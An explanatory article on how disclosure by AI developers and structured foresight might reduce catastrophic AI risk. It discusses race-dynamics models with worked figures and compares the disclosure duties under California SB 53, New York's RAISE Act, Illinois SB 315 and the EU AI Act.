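# Institutional transparency and collective foresight as tools for reducing AI risk

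## What do institutional transparency and collective foresight mean?

Institutional transparency, in AI governance, means that an organisation discloses its systems' risks and its own safeguards, decisions, plans and incidents. It may disclose them to the public, regulators, outside assessors, other developers or its own staff. Collective foresight means that several people or organisations pool their judgement to anticipate future AI capabilities and harms in a structured way. Researchers and governments have adopted both as ways to reduce catastrophic risk, which is the risk that an AI system causes mass casualties or very large damage.

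Institutional transparency and collective foresight depend on each other. People trying to anticipate AI's dangers need to know what the newest systems can already do, and the companies that build those systems hold much of that knowledge. A company's disclosures are of little use unless someone has thought about what they imply for the next system.

Neither term has one agreed definition, so any short definition is provisional. The British government's 2023 principles for AI regulation group transparency with explainability, the ability to give reasons for a system's output, while most of the newer laws and company commitments concern what an organisation tells people about its own conduct. The literature on foresight also lacks settled terms. Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues begin *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* by conceding that their subject "lacks definition and clarity", and Genus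 and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find so many labels and lineages in the field that they doubt anyone can characterise it definitively.

### Developers and their documents

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, such as writing, programming and analysing images, whereas older systems did one job each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier developers by any common definition. Whether a smaller company counts depends on the law, since each law sets its own threshold.

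Most of these companies publish a safety framework, a document that explains how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to train, use or release, and what it will do if so. A typical framework is built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to give an untrained person serious help in making a biological weapon. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the company promises to have certain stronger safeguards in place before it goes further. (The European Union's Code of Practice uses "systemic risk tiers" instead of capability thresholds.)

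When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities, the tests the company ran and the safeguards it added. The system card is most outsiders' main source on the model, but it tends to arrive on the day of release. By then, the developer may have been using the model in its own research and operations for weeks or months. A disclosure rule that takes effect only at release does not cover this use, which is called internal deployment.

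### What makes transparency "institutional"

The word "institutional" owes a good deal to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report with nearly sixty authors, several of them then at OpenAI. By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had no good way of telling whether any of them kept to those principles. The report compares this situation with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that surround flying, not because of the manufacturer's publicity about safety. It argues that AI lacked "verifiable claims", meaning statements precise enough that someone can bring evidence for or against them.

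Brundage and colleagues sorted the tools for checking such claims into institutional, software and hardware mechanisms. Institutional mechanisms are processes that shape or clarify the incentives of the people who develop AI, make those people's behaviour more visible, or let others hold them to account. The authors gave them four functions:

- clarifying an organisation's goals and values, as a code of conduct does;
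- making its development process more transparent, for instance through documentation or a published impact assessment;
- creating incentives to act responsibly, through a company's legal structure or through fines;
- getting developers to exchange information with each other.

Transparency is thus one of four functions. The report acknowledges that some important claims cannot be verified, and that governments and standards bodies still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest. Its institutional proposals were outside audits, red-team exercises (in which people deliberately attack a system to find its flaws), payments to people who report bias and safety problems, and the sharing of information about incidents.

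Interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, falls under software in this scheme. A company can have interpretability without institutional transparency, or the reverse, though people often confuse the two because both are meant to reveal something hidden. A company could understand its model thoroughly and tell nobody, or it could publish everything it knows about a model whose workings nobody understands. In the second case, readers would at least learn how little the company knows.

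Institutional transparency also differs from open release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can run and modify the model. Researchers with the weights can probe the model themselves, which a system card doesn't let them do. But they can't learn from the weights which tests the company ran and left out of its report, which employee objected, or how close the last attempted security breach came to succeeding. A company could disclose all of that without releasing its weights.

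### One test result, five audiences

How useful a disclosure is depends on who receives it. Suppose a developer builds a copy of a hospital's computer network and has its new model try 40 times to take over the network. The model succeeds 14 times, while its predecessor succeeded twice. The developer's safety framework sets the capability threshold at 20 successes in 40, so the company adds no new safeguards. But in 9 of the 26 failed attempts, the testing software crashed before the model had finished.

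Only the company's staff have all of this information from the start. The engineer who ran the test can see that if the model had succeeded in all 9 crashed attempts, its total would have been 23, which is over the threshold. She can ask for a rerun or object to the release. Brundage and colleagues say employees can play this part only if they are well informed about what their organisation is developing and comfortable raising concerns, and if management takes those concerns seriously. If the result never leaves the testing team, colleagues who already use the model inside the company will know no more than outsiders do.

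The main attraction of outside assessment is that someone whose career doesn't depend on the company can redo its engineers' calculations, provided that the company hands over the logs of each attempt as well as the total. Companies have some decent reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker. An assessor with privileged, secured access can check a claim without making any of these public.

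A regulator may have less technical skill than the assessor but can have more power. If the law allows it, the regulator can demand the rerun, ask why this company drew its line at 20 when a competitor drew it at 10, and penalise a false statement. It can also keep the record. Brundage and colleagues imagine a regulator asking how to trace the steps that led to an accident. After a real attack on a hospital, someone would want to know what the developer had seen in testing and when.

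Other developers will be most interested in the jump from 2 to 14. If they train their models in a similar way, they can expect a similar increase and test for it, ideally with stable software. They also learn that a competitor is testing seriously, which gives them one less excuse to cut corners. But competitors who share commercially sensitive plans may face antitrust problems, so they need to agree in advance on what they can tell each other.

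The public learns from the system card only that the model succeeded in 14 of 40 attempts, which is below the threshold. This is less than any other group gets, but it is still useful. Hospital security teams can hurry their updates, academics can question the threshold, journalists can compare the figure with the last model's, and everyone can later hold the company to what it wrote. But nobody can learn about the crashes from that figure. Publishing the full logs would reveal them, but would also give a worked example to anyone planning to attack a hospital. That is a good reason to give some audiences more detail than others. It is a weaker reason to leave the crashes out of the system card, since a sentence about them would not help an attacker.

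### Where the idea of foresight comes from

Foresight is meant to solve a problem older than modern AI, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them while they can still change the technology. Early on, change is easy but nobody knows enough to justify it, and by the time the harms are obvious, change has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been simple to alter the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but by then many other things depended on the car as it was. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article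 in the *UCLA Law Review*, adds that politics also makes late change difficult, because groups with an interest in keeping the technology gather around it and obstruct control.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes the same problem for AI and calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. AI differs from the motor car in one way that matters for transparency. In 1908 nobody had the missing knowledge, whereas an AI developer's testers may know about a dangerous ability some time before the rest of the world does. Some of the apparent ignorance about AI risks is therefore knowledge that has not been shared.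 Disclosure can reduce that part, but it does not help with harms that the developer has not thought of either.

Collingridge thought better prediction was impossible early in a technology's life, so he advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and cheaply and undo at little expense. Genus and Stirling list further strategies in his work that later writers tend to neglect, such as keeping several technical options open, making systems less sensitive to error and reducing experts' dogmatism.

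Croy objects that keeping decisions correctable costs money, because somebody has to monitor for errors and keep alternatives available, and no developer can spend everything on that. Deciding how much to spend requires predicting how frequent and how severe the mistakes will be. Under complete ignorance, there would be no reason to prefer the correctable path to any other. But Croy argues that ignorance is rarely complete. Forecasting the effects of the electric car in 1990 was far easier than forecasting those of the car in 1908, and most technologies fall somewhere in between, where people can make reliable predictions "by degrees". This seems right, and it means that foresight only has to be good enough to show where precautions are worth their cost.

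Two later traditions turned this into a programme. One is anticipatory governance. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), by the political scientist David Guston, describes it as a capacity, spread widely through society, to manage new technologies while that is still possible. It combines foresight with public engagement and "integration", which in practice meant bringing social scientists and humanists into contact with laboratory scientists. Guston's main case was American nanotechnology policy. He responded to three criticisms of the approach: that nanotechnology was too indistinct to govern, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that working so closely with scientists made the governors complicit in the scientists' hubris. He claimed that the approach could help push technology in a more humane direction, though it was not a complete solution.

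The criticisms apply unevenly to AI. Public unfamiliarity is less of an obstacle because at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. But using a chatbot teaches people little about how the next model could be misused. The charge of complicity has, if anything, become harder to answer, because much of the foresight about AI comes from people employed or paid by developers.

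The other tradition is responsible innovation. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten gave it its best-known form in a 2013 paper, with four dimensions:

- **Anticipation** is systematic thinking about possible effects, including unintended ones, through exercises such as "what if" scenarios.
- **Reflexivity** is innovators' scrutiny of their own assumptions and purposes, including whether they should be doing the work at all.
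- **Inclusion** means bringing in the public, affected groups and a range of experts.
- **Responsiveness** is the capacity to change course when new knowledge, public values or emerging risks call for it.

British research funders adopted a version of this around 2014, and the European Commission built a related one into its research programme. Anticipation here means exploring possibilities, which its advocates distinguish from prediction. Collective foresight about AI is broader, since it also includes aggregate forecasts, which combine several people's numerical estimates into one.

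"Responsible AI" is mostly a different idea from responsible innovation. Its frameworks tend to list properties a system should have, such as fairness, robustness and privacy, whereas responsible innovation is about how people decide what to build. Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State University who studies risk and innovation, has pressed this distinction. According to ASU News' *Professor argues for risk-innovation framework in responsible AI advancement* (2024), he held up nanotechnology as a field that had involved philosophers and other academics alongside technologists, and complained that computer scientists had played too large a part in AI without adequately understanding its social consequences.

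The most damaging criticism of responsible innovation comes from Genus and Stirling, who are broadly sympathetic to it. They argue that the literature neglects accountability and offers little on power. Organisers invite the public to discuss a technology, but others make the key commitments elsewhere, often earlier, so participants discuss how to carry out a plan that none of them chose. A foresight exercise can fail in the same way if participants correctly identify a danger but have no power over the people who would need to act on it.

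### From GPT-2 to the first laws

OpenAI provided an early test case in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text fluently, but withheld the largest version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading material. Over the next nine months it released successively larger versions while it and its partners looked for misuse. It published the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers objected at the time that the danger was exaggerated and that withholding the model mainly hindered those who wanted to study it. The staged release was correctable in Collingridge's sense because the company could stop at any stage, though it could not take back a version once people had downloaded it. The decision was OpenAI's own, and no outsider had the authority to review it.

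In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement on its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society. A year later they replaced the requirement with a checklist. Under the original requirement, thousands of researchers had to anticipate harms separately, each for their own paper, so they pooled very little of their foresight.

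Governments became seriously involved in 2023. In October, a US executive order required developers of the most advanced models to share safety test results with the government. In November, ministers from 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in England. At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish how they would assess severe risks, to set thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Most of today's safety frameworks are based on these commitments. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated such a framework during 2025.

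All of this was voluntary except the American executive order, which a new administration revoked in early 2025. Legislators have since begun to turn some of the promises into legal requirements through the European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice, and state laws in California and New York.

### Does a race leave time for any of this?

In April 2025, Maynard's research group, the ASU Future of Being Human initiative, published the bluntest objection to the whole approach, *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development*. The title page credits OpenAI's AI systems o1 and Deep Research with preparing the text, and Maynard with reviewing and editing it. The paper assesses existing governance against *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors in which AI systems speed up AI research while companies and governments compete to stay ahead.

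The argument is that responsible innovation assumes people have time to think, enough openness to share what they know, and a willingness to deliberate together, and that a race takes these away. When capabilities jump every month, the technology under public consultation is superseded before the consultation ends. When a lead over rivals is worth a great deal, companies and states guard what they have found. Ethics boards and voluntary principles then lack the conditions they depend on. The text cites signs that this had already begun: technology firms had cut their ethics teams, the industry had ignored a 2023 open letter from more than 1,000 experts calling for a pause in the largest training runs, and the American duty to share test results had lasted little more than a year.

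These examples show that safeguards give way under pressure, but they are weaker evidence that speed was the cause. The open letter failed because nobody who signed it could stop a training run at a company that wanted to continue, not because its signatories deliberated too slowly. Genus and Stirling had pointed to this gap in accountability years earlier, in technologies that moved much more slowly. It would also be unwise to rely on some of the supporting statistics, such as the claim that fewer than 1% of companies had fully implemented data governance measures, because they come secondhand from a LinkedIn post about Stanford's AI Index.

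The ASU Future of Being Human initiative concludes that responsible innovation is "insufficient alone", but not that it is obsolete. It wants responsibility built into the infrastructure of AI development and enforced by international institutions. The options it lists include inspections modelled on nuclear safeguards, licences for the largest training runs and protection for whistleblowers. Maynard's own outlook is less bleak than the scenario, and in *education in the age of ai* Maynard writes that people cannot stop innovation but can steer it.

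The older literature contains a better reply. Before the race, people can deliberate, agree on what would count as dangerous, and write down what follows if a test shows it, so that no consultation is needed when the result comes in. This is the purpose of a capability threshold. Openness need not depend on goodwill either, since a law can require it of every competitor at once and so remove the advantage of secrecy. Both measures have weaknesses, which the initiative's text also identifies. A company that polices its own threshold can move it when a rival gets close, and a government that wants to win the race can repeal the law.

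Flexibility also slows development. Croy allowed that when time is short, as in the race to the moon or the search for a cure for AIDS, it can be reasonable to accept less of it, and people who run AI companies could make the same argument. But he added that slower development and easily corrected decisions are worthwhile where experience lets people reliably predict that a failure would be dangerous. The case for slowing down in a race therefore depends heavily on how well anyone can forecast what the next systems will do.

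## How are disclosure and foresight supposed to prevent a catastrophe?

A disclosure can prevent a catastrophe only if a developer detects a danger, records it and tells someone who can act. The recipient must then act in time, and the action must prevent the harm. Each step depends on an assumption that may be false.

1. Detection requires that the danger shows up in a test before it shows up in the world. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, point out that the capabilities of frontier systems are often unpredictable, and testers can easily miss an ability that they never thought to look for.
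2. Recording requires that people write down what their managers would rather not read. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima accident of 2011, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formally correct procedures.
3. Telling someone requires that the developer doesn't expect to lose too much by it. A developer may fear for its trade secrets and its reputation, or expect lawsuits, or suspect that its competitors will keep quiet.
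4. Acting in time requires a recipient that understands the report, has the authority and staff to respond, and still has time to do so. Kolt and colleagues add that a government recipient must be impartial and able to keep the information secure.
5. Preventing the harm requires that the response works and that nobody else's model does the same damage. Delaying a dangerous model achieves little if a rival releases an equally dangerous one a month later.

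Because all five steps have to succeed, small failure rates compound. If each step independently succeeded four times in five, all five would succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). A law that made the third step perfect would raise that to only 41%. In practice the failures probably cluster, because a company that tests carelessly is likely to keep poor records too. The process is therefore least reliable at the developers where people most need it.

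The fourth step is easier to strengthen, because several parties can receive the same report. If a regulator, a rival and an outside expert each had a 40% chance of responding well, at least one would do so 78% of the time, provided they didn't each leave the job to the others.

### What disclosure changes

Disclosure may improve the developer's own decisions. A company that has to explain its tests to outsiders has a reason to run better ones, and its managers have to justify a release with arguments that hold up to expert scrutiny. Kolt and colleagues want developers to report near misses as well as accidents. In 2024 the AI Incident Database, a public collection, held more than 2,000 reports, but it covered only tangible harms from systems already in use. Kolt and colleagues also admit that a legal duty to disclose test results may discourage some developers from testing rigorously. A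 disclosure law therefore probably has to require the tests as well as the report.

Customers, courts and the public can also put pressure on a developer. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* called transparency the only viable check on AI companies where no binding regulation exists. It criticized Google for releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing anything about the model's safety tests. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether Google had run any.

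Courts can use disclosures to decide what a careful company would have done. Kierans and colleagues describe an American case from 1932 about a tugboat that carried no working radio receiver. This was common practice, but the court still found that the tug's owner had breached its duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. By the same reasoning, if several developers publish a cheap and useful safety test, a developer that skips it will struggle to argue that it acted reasonably. But courts award damages after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay, so liability has to work mainly by deterrence.

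The threat of lawsuits could either encourage or discourage disclosure. Kierans and colleagues say that good documentation reduces a responsible developer's legal exposure, while Kolt and colleagues worry that disclosure increases it and suggest legal protection for companies that report. Both can be right, because records can help show in court that a company worked carefully or that its managers ignored a warning. A company that expects to ignore warnings therefore has a reason not to record them.

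Regulators need disclosure to know what to regulate. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Kolt and colleagues cite this as an example of regulators caught off guard. If a government received a report that a model had gained dangerous biological abilities, for example, its own experts could propose further tests.

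Developers can also learn from each other's mistakes. Under the reciprocity rule that Kolt and colleagues propose, only developers that contribute information receive any. This prevents free-riding, but a developer that refuses to report misses everyone else's warnings, even though its models may be the ones for which those warnings matter most.

Finally, disclosure may build trust between rivals. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, makes this case. It argues that competing companies may spend less on safety than all of them would prefer, because each fears that the others will get ahead if it slows down. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other to do so, when they gain more from cooperating together, and when they would all suffer if nobody did. It also helps if a company that cooperates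 alone loses little and one that exploits the others gains little. Disclosure mainly helps by increasing trust, but it may also limit the loss from cooperating alone, because a company that can see a rival breaking its word can stop holding back sooner.

### Lead time and the evidence dilemma

All five steps can succeed and still finish too late. Suppose the developer runs the hospital-network test from the previous section on 1 March, then releases the model and describes the result in a system card on 1 June. If hospitals need five months to strengthen their defences, attackers have a head start until November. If the developer warns hospitals as soon as it has the result, the head start shrinks to two months. To eliminate it, hospitals would have to start on 1 January, before any test of the model, when they would have only a forecast to act on.

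Foresight mainly provides this lead time. It also helps with detection, because people who have worked out which attacks might soon become possible know what to test for.

But earlier warnings rest on weaker evidence, which is the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe. The hospitals that start in January may spend five months preparing for an attack that never comes.

The evidence needed to justify a precaution depends on its cost. If preparing for an attack costs $2 million and would prevent $100 million of damage, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 2%. If preparing costs $50 million, the chance must be above 50%. Weak evidence can therefore justify cheap measures that are easy to undo, while expensive ones need stronger evidence. This calculation leaves out harms that are hard to put into dollars, because a badly aimed law can be difficult to repeal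 and can occupy regulators who should be working on something else.

A duty to disclose is a natural early measure because it produces evidence whether or not the danger is real. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, gives this as the reasoning behind California's disclosure law, SB 53. But developers keep building more capable systems while the evidence accumulates, so this approach works only if convincing evidence arrives before the catastrophe does. If the catastrophe is itself the first convincing evidence, gathering evidence has the same result as waiting.

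### A model in which knowledge makes a race more dangerous

The strongest theoretical objection is that rival teams can take more risk when they know more about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) found this in a simple mathematical model of an AI race.

The model has these parts:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ.
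- Each team chooses its level of precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete).
- A team's score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

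Each team chooses the level of precautions that is best for it given what the others choose, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners, because a team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge. The table applies their formulas to two teams, A and B, with e = 1 and µ = 2. The middle columns show the risk of disaster in a close race and in a lopsided one, and the last column shows the average risk over all possible pairs of capabilities.

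| What each team knows | Winner's precautions, s (at most 1) | Risk if A has 1.2 and B has 1.0 | Risk if A has 1.8 and B has 0.4 | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | µ / 2e | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability, x | x / (1 + e) | 40% | 10% | 33% |
| Both capabilities, which differ by Δ | Δ / e | 80% | 0% | 42% |

The 80% comes from B's temptation to overtake. Suppose A leads by Δ and takes precautions s. To get ahead, B has to lower its own precautions to just under s − Δ, which is also its chance of success. If B accepts second place, it can expect (1 − e) × s from A's success. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when these two values are equal, at s = Δ / e. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), A has to cut its precautions to 0.2 to keep B from trying to overtake. If A doesn't know that B is so close, it keeps them at 0.6. In the lopsided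 race, knowledge makes A safer because A can see that B is no threat.

Disclosure moves teams from knowing only their own capability to knowing everyone's, which in this example raises the average risk from 33% to 42%. The teams are safest when they don't know even their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to this ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers constantly measure their own models, and no transparency policy can undo that knowledge, so this result has little to do with disclosure.

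Even the direction of that change depends on the model's parameters. With e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the average risk is 50% if the teams know nothing about capabilities, 78% if each knows only its own and 67% if each also knows its rivals'. Here disclosure between rivals makes the race safer, though the risk is still very high.

The result also depends on what the model leaves out. Most disclosures are meant mainly to reveal that a danger exists, but the teams in the model already know exactly how dangerous it is to skimp on precautions. The model has no regulators, courts or customers. The team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Each team chooses its precautions once, without seeing the others' choices, and cannot respond or make a deal. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust and so make agreements harder to reach.

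### What later models change

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states developing a dangerous military technology and drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. A state's chance of winning is instead 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning, so the outcome is almost entirely luck. The same lead gives 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20.

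In one model of an AI race, making capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private only when decisiveness is high. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the crossover comes at a decisiveness of about m = 6. When luck matters a lot, a state that learns its rival is close gains little by cutting corners on safety. Public information also stops weak states from taking risks in a race they can't win.

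Whether this is reassuring about AI depends on how decisive the AI race is, which nobody knows. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and to rise once the route to success is clear. If AI systems start to speed up AI research, a small lead could quickly become a large one, and public knowledge of who is ahead would be most dangerous then. Hype about rapid and certain progress can also make developers behave as though the race were decisive when it isn't.

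Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases:

- The missile race of the 1950s shows the danger of secrecy when the gap is large.
- The space race after Sputnik shows the danger of openness when the gap is small.
- South Africa's hidden nuclear programme set off no race.
- The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked partly because most states know that they are far behind.

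Fitting four cases into four boxes doesn't test a theory, and the missile case is weaker evidence than it seems. The American air force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles in response. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000, so most of the build-up came after the misunderstanding ended.

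In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) study two firms that each decide when to stop advancing for good. When the risk is high relative to the profit from going further, each firm would rather stop if the other does too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will see this and follow. If each firm takes long enough to learn that the other has stopped, it is possible that neither ever stops, in which case disaster is certain.

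More transparency doesn't always help. If the firms only partly trust each other to be rational, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. Early stopping becomes stable again once detection is very fast.

In the second paper, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let the firms slow down, pause and start again while safety research advances at a fixed speed. A firm's rival sees a new model only when the firm deploys it, after a delay. Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' maximum speed and the delay is six months. A firm that secretly abandons a joint slowdown can then build up a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. What this temptation does depends on the level of risk:

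- At low risk the firms race however short the delay.
- At intermediate risk they can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is below a certain limit.
- At high risk they can keep to it even with a long delay.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators who work inside the company. But transparency only makes a joint slowdown possible, because in this model both firms racing remains an equilibrium at every length of delay, and the firms still have to choose the better equilibrium. Both papers also assume that firms know how the risk grows with capability, but real developers don't know this.

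These results seem to differ from those of Armstrong and colleagues because the teams can respond to each other. Knowledge of a rival is often harmful if a team can use it only to decide how many corners to cut, but it can keep both teams safe if the team can use it to hold the rival to a bargain.

### Revealing capabilities and revealing safeguards

In the 2013 model, teams learn about each other's capabilities but never see each other's precautions. Armstrong and colleagues don't examine what would happen if they did, but it can be worked out from the model's payoffs. Suppose A has a capability of 1.2 and B has 1.0, as before, but enmity is now 0.5. If the teams know only each other's capabilities, A takes precautions of 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. A's expected payoff is 0.4 and B's is 0.2. If both took full precautions, A would still win, the risk would be zero, and the payoffs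 would rise to 1 and 0.5.

But if B expects A to take full precautions, B can win by lowering its own to just under 0.8, for a payoff of almost 0.8. A therefore needs to see B's safeguards, and be able to respond, before it can take full precautions without being undercut. Disclosure also has to be mutual, because if only one company reveals its safeguards, its rivals may learn how far they can cut theirs and still overtake it.

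The models therefore give some support to sharing safeguards more freely than capabilities, and Kolt and colleagues divide information in roughly this way. Under their proposal, governments, other developers and independent experts all receive test results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards, but only governments learn how a developer trains its models and what it plans next. Kolt and colleagues admit that the division is untidy. A technique for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard, but it also makes the model more useful. And when a developer shares a test result that reveals a dangerous ability, rivals learn how capable the model is.

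Rivals also cannot always keep their capabilities to themselves. The joint slowdown that Fudenberg and Koh describe requires each firm to know whether the other has sped up. An inspector could confirm that a developer is within an agreed limit without revealing its scores, so its rival would know that the bargain holds but not how close the race is. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper on technology races between states, analyses another kind of bargain, in which the state that is behind gives up one risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

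### Helping attackers and imitators

Disclosure can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent, for example if attackers obtain the full logs of the hospital test or a list of a safeguard's weaknesses.

Imitators don't need that much detail. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that just showing something is possible can attract more competitors, and that spying probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. Economists who study research races have long treated such spillovers as a normal effect of disclosure. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models a race in which firms may keep an intermediate success secret. In that model, a spillover can occur only if a firm succeeds soon after the race begins.

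The usual reply is to give sensitive details only to a restricted audience. Under Kolt and colleagues' scheme, incident reports to other developers describe the dangerous use but omit the model's design, training methods and data. Developers may remove their names from reports to competitors and experts, but not from those to governments, and may send the most dangerous findings to only some parts of a government. Anonymity may not last, because there are so few frontier developers that readers can sometimes guess who ran a test from how it was done.

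Restricting who sees a disclosure reduces the hazard but doesn't remove it. The information that Kolt and colleagues would share with experts and other developers includes whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. If 20 organisations hold such a report and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18%.

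A confidential report also depends entirely on its few recipients, because customers, courts and voters can't act on what they don't know. If the recipients do nothing, nobody else knows enough to complain. A reader commenting on Transformer's article raised a related worry, that compulsory disclosure might drive models underground.

One compromise is to publish the finding but restrict access to the method. The public then learns that a model gives amateurs serious help with biological weapons, but not which questions produced the help. Attackers learn at least that the model is worth trying, so the timing matters. In cybersecurity, which Kierans and colleagues offer as one precedent for AI, researchers commonly report a software flaw privately to its maker and publish it once the maker has had time to fix it. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks. Hospitals, laboratories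 and public health agencies may need much longer to prepare for a new kind of attack, so either the finding has to stay secret longer or the warning has to come earlier.

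## What must AI developers disclose by law?

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that set some of what AI developers must disclose, to whom and how soon. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Safety and Security chapter of its Code of Practice explains how providers of the most capable models can meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that it complies in some other way.

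The three state laws share most of their wording. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) describes the New York law as the second major state effort of its kind, after California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The amendments bring the law into line with SB 53, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Under the European regime, developers instead send the full documents to a regulator and publish summaries.

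| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers training a model with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue threshold |
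| What the developer publishes | Safety framework; a transparency report with each release | Same as California | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What only the authorities receive | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Same as California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Same as New York | Full framework and model reports; incident reports |
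| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal compliance | Same as California | Same as California | In published summaries, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |

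### Who has to disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Reaching that number would take nearly five months on 20,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Companies that only build products on someone else's model are not frontier developers.

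A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework or the results of their risk assessments. Smaller ones must still report serious incidents and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they have to publish seven basic facts, such as the developer's web address, the release date and the languages the model supports, but not the model's safety test results.

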